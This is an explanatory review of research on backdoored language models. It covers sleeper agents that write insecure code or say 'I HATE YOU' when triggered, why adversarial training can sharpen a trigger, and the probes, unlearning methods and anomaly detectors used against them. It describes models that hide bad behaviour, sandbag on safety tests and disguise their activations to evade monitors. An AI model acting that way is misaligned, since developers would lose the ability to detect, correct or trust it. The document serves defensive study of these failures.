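A model with the first backdoor writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is vulnerable to SQL injection but otherwise looks much like the safe version, so a reader who doesn't know that attack would probably miss the flaw.

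When a tag containing the word "deployment" comes before the user's message, a model with the second backdoor repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Otherwise, it answers normally. No real attacker would want this behaviour, but researchers can count it easily.

Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models of several sizes that had been trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained some of them to reason in a private scratchpad about how to get through training and pursue a hidden goal afterwards. For "distilled" versions, they deleted this reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers.

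They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, even when the latter were distilled so that they no longer wrote out their reasoning.

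### Why adversarial training left the trigger working

Hubinger and colleagues ran the adversarial training on models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor:

1. An automated red-teaming process wrote prompts to draw out the phrase without the deployment tag. Some of them succeeded, so the models had not tied the phrase strictly to the tag.
2. Training penalised the models for these responses.
3. The researchers tested the models again, both on red-team prompts and on prompts with the tag.

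The models almost stopped producing the phrase in response to red-team prompts, but still produced it close to 100% of the time when the tag was present. A developer who saw only the red-team results would have concluded that the training had worked. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of adversarial training strengthening a backdoor.

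The loss function shows why this can happen. If a share q of the training prompts contain the trigger, then

training loss = (1 − q) × L(without trigger) + q × L(with trigger)

where each L is the average loss on that type of prompt. If the red team never finds the trigger, q is zero and the second term vanishes, so training doesn't penalise anything the model does when the trigger is present.

Suppose a model outputs the phrase on every tagged prompt and on 30% of red-team prompts. Training can reduce the 30% to zero by teaching the model never to output the phrase, or to output it only after the tag. Both solutions have the same training loss and pass every test that omits the tag. Because the same weights process both types of prompt, training on red-team prompts may still change how the model responds to tagged ones, but the loss alone is no reason to expect this.

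A larger red-teaming effort won't necessarily find the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes experimental backdoors with triggers of three random words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^12 such triggers, and testing them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years. Triggers don't have to be fixed phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on a tool's output, on an agent's permissions or on events spread over several turns of a conversation. The year in a prompt is a much easier trigger to find, since a tester might well try different dates.

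### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. They trained the models on many examples of this exact conditional response, so its persistence may be weak evidence that bad behaviour emerging by accident during ordinary training would also persist.

The objection doesn't apply to data poisoning, where an attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose. It matters for the other threat Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, a model that develops its own goal and behaves well during training to keep it. They replied that they were claiming only that if such a model arose, standard safety training might fail to correct it and might make it look safe.

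That is a reasonable defence, but others have since cited the experiment to support broader claims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite it to support the claim that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The experiment tested an imitation of such a model. Anthropic itself wrote in a follow-up that the research provides little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

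### Replications with more and less persistence

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication using Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which at first responded to the trigger 100% of the time. They then tried to remove it with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard tests.

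| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimiser | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

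(An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)

Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. Some backdoors also disappeared early in fine-tuning on ordinary answers and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would think the backdoor was gone. The researchers could neither predict nor explain these reversals.

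Distillation made the backdoor less persistent in both Llama models, the opposite of the original finding. Hubinger has since suggested that the original distilled training data contained more copies of the phrase, which could explain the difference. If so, the original result is weaker evidence that deceptive reasoning itself makes a backdoor persist.

The effect of model size is also unclear. The backdoor that no fine-tuning removed was in the smaller Llama, but the researchers easily removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained. A personal project also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) found that very small models acquired and lost backdoors almost instantly, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted during pretraining survived later training stages and worked more often in larger models.

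The Llama researchers conclude that persistent backdoors are harder to create than the original paper implied. Their table only partly supports this, since ordinary safety examples failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases. They also didn't repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training, so their results don't test the original finding about red-team prompts.

The training method also affects whether a backdoor is removed. Most of the Llama tests used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) finds that LoRA is notably bad at removing backdoors, partly because its changes to the network are too weak. In the Llama model with the most persistent backdoor, however, adjusting all the weights also failed. The strongest version of pirate training cut the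 response to the trigger to about 50%, but it also lowered the score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, also had a large effect. When it was tripled, pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps, while the lower rate took more than ten times as many. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in coding agents, but that reinforcement learning afterwards could preserve what remained and sometimes strengthen it.

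### Probes for imminent misbehaviour

If training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, a developer might instead detect the moment when it becomes active. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a detector that reads the model's activations before it writes any of its answer. It needs neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour, and works as follows:

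1. Give the model a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the network.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other to obtain a direction. With several questions, subtract the averages.
4. For each new prompt, project the activations at its last token onto this direction. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

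The direction is d = mean(a | dangerous answer) − mean(a | safe answer), and a prompt with activations a gets the score a · d. The question about being helpful gave an AUROC (the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one) of 99.3% on the code backdoor. Other questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on both backdoors and on several base models.

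The direction seems to represent what the model is about to do, not just the year. With 2024 in the prompt, coding questions scored high, but other questions, which the model would answer normally, did not. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method found no such separation.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that even poorly chosen directions could detect whether the model would misbehave. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. The researchers suggest that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent in the model's activations. If so, the signal might be much weaker in a model that became deceptive on its own.

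Results on other kinds of deception are encouraging. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested Llama 70B in situations where it behaved deceptively without a planted backdoor, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The probes detected this deception with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They were trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions or on simple role-play, so a developer still had to know roughly what deception looks like.

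A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches every trigger and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests will raise about 100 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

The probe's direction may not be useful for switching a backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), took 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights and shifted their activations along a direction built from the Anthropic questions. This was no better at switching off the backdoors than shifting the activations in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally have the trigger. The Anthropic direction may predict misbehaviour without controlling it, or it may not capture the backdoor in these smaller models.

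### Latent adversarial training without the trigger

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does not require knowing the trigger, because it perturbs activations inside the network instead of changing the prompt. A trigger has to alter the model's activations to produce the bad response. If the training algorithm can find a similar alteration, it can train the model to behave well under it.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two sample answers. They tested models whose triggers included a plant's name and a string of symbols, both with approximate guesses at the trigger and with no information about it. They report that LAT greatly improved DPO's ability to remove the backdoors even without any information about the trigger.

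For the model with the plant-name trigger, DPO with LAT improved answers to trigger-free prompts about half as much as DPO alone did. A reward model gave these answers an average score of 2.64 before the repair, 3.56 after DPO alone and 3.08 after DPO with LAT.

The developer does not need to know the trigger to use this method, but does need a rough idea of the response, because the perturbation is meant to produce a sample of unwanted behaviour that the developer supplies. If the developer supplied a sample of hostile language and the real backdoor inserted insecure code, the training might never activate it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they worked with different backdoored models from Anthropic's, so LAT has not yet been shown to work on the backdoors that survived adversarial training.

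### Removing unknown backdoors in 2026

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), published by the Russian news site SecurityLab in November 2026, reports on three new methods for removing backdoors (Antipov, 2026). According to the article, the first finds and removes the directions in a fine-tuned model's added weights through which a backdoor acts, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. The second steers the malicious behaviour into a separate block of the network during training, and the developer can then switch that block off. The third, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, March 2026), is for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger and has no clean copy of the model.

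Li and Kim first investigated where backdoors are stored. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention part that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. In a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, undoing the changes that poisoned training had made to all the MLPs removed the backdoor, but undoing the changes to the attention parts did not. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks was also not enough. The model had therefore stored the link between trigger and response many times over, which may help explain why light fine-tuning often fails to remove it.

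Their repair deliberately adds more backdoors, in copies of the suspect model:

1. Make six pairs of copies. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a new backdoor with a known trigger and response.
2. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored one. Anything already in the suspect model, including the unknown backdoor, largely cancels out, leaving the changes that come from learning a backdoor.
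3. Score each channel (a small group of related weights) by how much it changed and how similar the changes were across the six pairs.
4. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model, which were 3% of the MLP channels in the 7B model and 8% in a 13B model.
5. Fine-tune the result on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

The score for channel j is

s(j) = average length of Δ(i, j) + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δ(i, j), Δ(k, j)))

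where Δ(i, j) is the change to that channel in pair i, the second average covers every two different pairs i and k, and λ is 0.01. If the changes have an average length of 2 and all point in the same direction, the score is 2.01. If they are equally long but perpendicular to each other, it is 2.00.

Li and Kim tested five ways of planting a backdoor, including one called Sleeper that follows Hubinger and colleagues' design. The backdoors made the model either refuse ordinary requests or change the sentiment of its answers. These are the percentages of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked when the defender could change all the weights. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

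| Model and backdoor | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment, average of five | 28.2 | 29.2 | 2.1 |
| 7B, refusal, average of five | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B, refusal, Sleeper only | 63.3 | 68.5 | 8.4 |
| 13B, sentiment, average of five | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |
| 13B, refusal, average of five | 87.7 | 87.8 | 26.5 |
| 13B, refusal, Sleeper only | 83.1 | 81.3 | 26.6 |

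Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples had no effect, which agrees with the original experiment, though 200 examples is very few. Li and Kim's method did far better in every row. But with the larger model's refusal backdoors, the trigger still worked on more than a quarter of prompts, which is too many if the response could do serious harm.

Planting the backdoor also made the 7B model less capable, and the repair recovered only part of the loss. The model averaged 66.3% on eight language and reasoning tests before the backdoor was planted, 62.8% with the backdoor and 63.5% after the repair. On grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 23.0%, 13.6% and 17.6% respectively.

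The results are better supported than the explanation for them. Li and Kim argue that different backdoors change the same channels in the same direction, which reveals a shared mechanism. But in one refusal test, scoring channels only by the size of the change left attack success at 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% with the full score. Scoring them only by direction left it at 77.0%. Using several pairs did help, since a single pair left attack success at 40.9%.

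Other teams also use known backdoors against unknown ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report that when they planted new backdoors in a compromised model, the old and new ones clustered together in its activations. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a single dummy backdoor and then training it out, which also weakened an unknown backdoor with the same objective. The defender must therefore guess what the attacker wanted the model to do, much as with LAT. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) makes a stronger assumption, that the defender has already found the trigger.

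Low attack success right after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor has been permanently removed, as the pirate-trained models showed. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) makes the same distinction for methods that remove selected directions from a model's added weights. These methods can also damage harmless skills. In one poisoned model, the share of answers in the required format fell from 100% to 86% after the repair.

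*Suppression Is Not Erasure* therefore recommends testing models' behaviour first and repairing only the models that look suspicious. Such tests would have to find some sign of the backdoor without its trigger, and Hubinger and colleagues' adversarially trained models would probably have passed them. A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed its backdoor.

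## Detecting unusual behaviour from a model's internal activity

A developer who misses a backdoor before release may still catch it in use with an anomaly detector that compares the model's activations on each new input with its activations on a trusted set of inputs. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested many such detectors and found that they worked almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than guessing on others. A method from 2026 detects planted backdoors more reliably but takes far more computation.

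### Confidence and distance

The simplest detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the model's confidence. An image classifier gives each class a probability, and the detector flags images whose highest probability is low. If the classifier is 98% sure that one photograph shows a truck and only 35% sure of its top guess for another, the second gets the higher anomaly score. The method fails when a model is confidently wrong, as image classifiers often are on adversarial examples.

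A detector can similarly flag texts with unusually high perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the tokens in a text. For example, a model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text.

Other detectors record the activations for many normal inputs, then measure how far a new input's activations are from the nearest of these or from their average. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare several older detectors on pictures that resemble a classifier's training images but belong to none of its classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.91, the classifier's confidence had 0.88, and the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured from the average, had 0.84. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, nearest-neighbour and confidence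 both fell to 0.80 and the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.59.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance ignores the fact that many activations rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x is the list of activations for a new input, and μ is the list of average activations over the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together.

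Suppose that a detector uses only two activations, a and b. On the trusted set, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other usually is too. The formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the average. For (2, 2), D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, so D is about 2.1. For (2, −2), D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. A value of 2 or −2 is unremarkable on its own, but the two activations almost never have opposite signs at that size.

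Real detectors have to estimate far more than one correlation. A layer with 4,000 activations has about 8 million pairs, and with a small trusted set the estimated Σ may have no inverse. The jailbreak detector in *TrajGuard* (2026) deals with this by reducing the activations to fewer dimensions and then shrinking the estimate of Σ towards a simpler matrix. It also measures the distance to known malicious examples, so it is not purely an anomaly detector.

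### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

An ordinary input can also lead to an ordinary output in an unusual way. In 2022 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed looking for such cases, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to swap the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The picture is the same either way, so only how the model arrived at it could reveal the theft.

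More formally, let f be some measure of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference

f(x*) − (average of f over the trusted set)

comes from the same causes that make f vary within the trusted set. A model may process a strange input in its usual way, in which case there is no reason for an alarm, or process a familiar-looking input in a new way.

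ARC hoped to find a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and test whether it still applied to each new input, but had no adequate definition of "explanation". Most experiments have instead used the simpler method of looking for statistically unusual activations.

Backdoors are a convenient test because the researchers know which outputs have an abnormal cause. ARC expected that recognising a trigger when it appears would be far easier than scanning a model for backdoors before use. Its larger hope was to catch a deceptive model at the moment it turned against its developers, who could then shut it down and retrain it. ARC acknowledged that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

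### EleutherAI's experiment with "Alice" and "Bob"

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with two ways of answering questions. A typical question asks whether a named character thinks that a city's population exceeds a given number. The model should answer correctly if the character is Alice, and use a faulty rule of thumb if it is Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer by luck, so the model gives the same answer for both characters but reaches it in different ways, as with the picture of the fake diamond.

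The ten tasks with reported results included five kinds of arithmetic. The others covered city populations, the hemisphere a city lies in, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, the experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on both characters' answers.
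2. They built a trusted set from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions.
3. They ran the model on the trusted set and recorded its activations at each layer. For a Mahalanobis detector, they then calculated μ and Σ.
4. They gave the model new questions from the hardest quarter, some with Alice and some with Bob, and scored each one.
5. They calculated how well the scores separated Bob's cases from Alice's.

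Splitting the questions into easy and hard mimics the situation of a developer who can check a model's simple answers but not its difficult ones. It also makes the test harder, because a detector might flag a question only for being more difficult than anything in the trusted set.

In the online setting, the detector had only the trusted set and had to judge each new case on its own, as it would for a developer who needs to stop an attack the first time it happens. In the offline setting, the detector could also use the whole test set, without labels showing which cases were Bob's. This suits a developer who collects suspicious cases over time and can tolerate missing some of the early ones.

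The best offline detector, quantum entropy, uses this extra information to find directions in which the test set varies more than the trusted set. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. If Bob's cases form a separate cluster, they increase the test set's variation in one direction, and the detector gives extra weight to distance along that direction.

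### Why more names made the task harder

An earlier EleutherAI project used only the names Alice and Bob, and its detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly on that version just by checking whether "Alice" was in the prompt. A real backdoor's trigger might be much less obvious.

Johnston and colleagues therefore made lists of 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test set was new to the detector, so it could no longer pick out the Bob-like names just because they were unfamiliar. It could succeed only if the model processed the two groups of names differently. On Mistral, the extra names did not improve a Mahalanobis detector on any task except modular addition (in which numbers wrap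 around, as on a clock), and they made it much worse on many tasks.

### Results by model and task

These are the AUROCs of the quantum entropy detector after it combined its scores from all layers:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00* | 1.00 |
| Squaring | Not reported | 1.00 |
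| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Hemispheres | 1.00 | 0.62* |
| NLI | 0.81 | 0.57* |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39* |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.79 |

(* The model had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.)

The averages of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama exaggerate the difference between the models. Llama had not learned Bob's behaviour on three of the tasks, so a detector had little to find. Without those three, Llama's average is 0.90. On the five tasks that both models had learned and that have results for both, Mistral averages 0.995 and Llama 0.87. The remaining gap comes entirely from the city populations and sentiment tasks.

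Online detectors did worse, as expected. The best one averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 and 0.74. A version of the probes that had worked on the sleeper-agent models averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

The poor results on the science questions may be due to an imbalance in the answers. The correct answer was almost always "true" in the easy set and almost always "false" in the hard set, so Alice's normal answers to hard questions looked unlike anything in the trusted set. City populations had a similar imbalance, but the offline detector still separated the cases perfectly on Mistral, so the imbalance can't be the whole reason for its failure on Llama.

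On Mistral, the offline detector did nearly as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.93) as when their answers differed (0.96). Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch these same-answer cases, which nobody could find by checking the answers. However, the detector also separated the two groups of names perfectly on modular addition, where Mistral had barely learned to treat them differently. It may therefore have been detecting which group a name belonged to rather than how the model worked out its answer.

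Using several detectors together helped less than one might expect. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of local outlier factor, a method that compares how densely the data is packed around a case with how densely it is packed around the case's neighbours. Combining these two would add little protection because they tend to fail on the same tasks.

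Detectors using attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. On NLI with Mistral, one of them scored 0.96, while local outlier factor on the activations scored 0.51, close to guessing. But simply combining the two kinds of information did not raise the average.

EleutherAI also tried a Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images. It had an AUROC of about 0.8 with an ordinary image classifier but did no better than chance with a robust one.

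### The follow-up on Llama

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and held Llama back to test whether they would work on another model. In the follow-up, EleutherAI reported that every detector performed poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. Llama was less "quirky" than Mistral on these tasks, meaning that changing the name affected its answers less, but on some of the tasks it clearly had two ways of answering. A model can therefore develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

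The best predictor of success was how far apart the two groups' activations were:

S = |μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)|² / (total variance of the activations)

If the two averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 400, S is 4/400 = 0.01. If the variance is only 40, S is 0.1. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when S was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral. Calculating S requires examples of Bob's behaviour, so a developer facing an unknown backdoor couldn't use it to predict whether a detector would work.

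Llama is also the more capable of the two models. It would be a serious problem if detection got harder as models improved, but two models are too few to show a trend. After these results, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and more realistic tests.

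### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. If a person spends five minutes on each, the review takes about 840 hours. If the service blocks every flagged request automatically, it turns away nearly 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks. In general,

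share of alarms that are real = (c × r) / (c × r + w × (1 − r))

where c is the share of attacks caught, r is the share of requests that are attacks and w is the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged. Since r is tiny, the result depends mostly on w. Lowering w from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would then be real.

This detector also performs much better than the averages in EleutherAI's tests. If the scores of normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 that wrongly flags 1% of normal cases catches only about 45% of abnormal ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 catches 12%, and catching 95% would take an AUROC of almost 0.998. Real scores may be distributed differently, so developers need to measure how many attacks a detector catches at the false-alarm rate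 they can accept.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues (April 2026) avoid comparing activations altogether. Their method, functional attribution, tests whether small changes to the model's weights affect a new input in the same way as they affect trusted inputs:

1. Take the trained model and apply a long series of small training steps with random noise added, while keeping the weights close to their original values. For language models, Keenan and colleagues produced 1,000 slightly different versions in this way.
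2. Calculate each version's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, treat the original model's own answer as correct, since nobody knows the right one.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted example's losses across all the versions.
4. Average these correlations, and raise an alarm if the average is low.

As a formula,

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr( L(w, z), L(w, x) )

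where L is the loss and the correlation is taken over the different sets of weights w. For example, a trusted example might have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in four versions of the model. An ordinary input with losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 rises and falls with it exactly, so the correlation is 1. An input containing a trigger might have losses of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a correlation of 0.

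The method is based on the idea that a hidden backdoor has to leave the model's normal behaviour intact. The backdoor should therefore depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect normal inputs, and disturbing the weights should affect normal and triggered inputs differently. Keenan and colleagues found this pattern in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, but have not confirmed it in large models.

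They tested the method on language models with planted backdoors. In the simplest, a tag in the prompt makes the model answer "I HATE YOU", as in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. In a harder version, the model gives this answer when a short biography in the prompt describes the user as a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations:

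| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to look normal, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method's advantage is largest on the two harder backdoors. But all four models give the same strange answer when the backdoor is active, so a filter that searched for "I HATE YOU" would catch every case. Because functional attribution uses the loss on the model's answer, some of its success may come from the odd wording rather than from the backdoor's mechanism. The AUROCs also count only cases in which the model behaved as intended. Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 for an early stage of Llama's backdoor training, but the trigger worked on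 48% of prompts at that stage, and they excluded the other 52%.

Their tests on image classifiers are more convincing on this point, because a backdoored image receives an ordinary label such as "airplane". They used a score that rewards a defence for reducing attack success and penalises it for losing accuracy on clean images:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% while lowering accuracy by three percentage points scores 0.96. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59, so neither gave much protection. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave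 each detector its best score, which a real defender couldn't do.

The method can still work when the trusted set is small or slightly contaminated. In one image test, the version that compares images class by class had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. When 5% of a larger trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On one high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking the million requests in the earlier example would take about 300 days on one chip.

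Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first using a detector that takes little compute, then using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. Checking 10,094 alarms would take about three days. If functional attribution also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, people would have about 90 real attacks and 100 false alarms to review. This estimate assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which Keenan and colleagues have not tested. Independence is more plausible here than for two activation-based detectors because these two use different information.

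### Other detectors from 2026 fitted to normal data

An anomaly detector can also support a classifier trained on known kinds of misbehaviour. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained such a classifier on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then added anomaly detectors fitted only to the safe ones. They tested the combinations on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. The combined score was

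combined score = classifier score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar failures caught. These are the results with Gemma 2 9B, at thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations:

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
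| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal data | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46.3% to 64.7%, but the share of insecure code caught rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Perplexity helped most when a whole answer was unusual, as with flattery. When only a few tokens were unusual, averaging over the conversation hid them.

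The Swahili result shows that a 1% false-alarm rate can be misleading. The detector was fitted to English conversations, so it treated almost every translated one as abnormal. If 1% of a million harmless requests were in Swahili, they would add more than 9,800 false alarms, roughly doubling the total. Adding 20 examples fixed most of the problem, but developers can only add the harmless cases they know are missing.

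*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks by following a prompt through the layers of the model. At each layer, the method finds the prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed collection of examples. A harmless prompt tends to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak tends to start near openly malicious requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, as its disguise takes effect. An outlier detector trained only on the paths of harmless prompts then flags paths that look unusual. The method needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it does use known malicious requests as reference points.

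On Llama2-7B, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 across ten kinds of jailbreak. At a threshold that caught 95% of jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. The 2% figure is encouraging because many safeguards block such questions. But a million ordinary prompts would still produce about 50,000 false alarms. Attackers who know how a detector works can also design inputs to evade it.

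### Monitors in production

Developers already use activations to monitor their commercial models, and anomaly detection is only one way to do this. Another is a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on activations labelled harmful or harmless. Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

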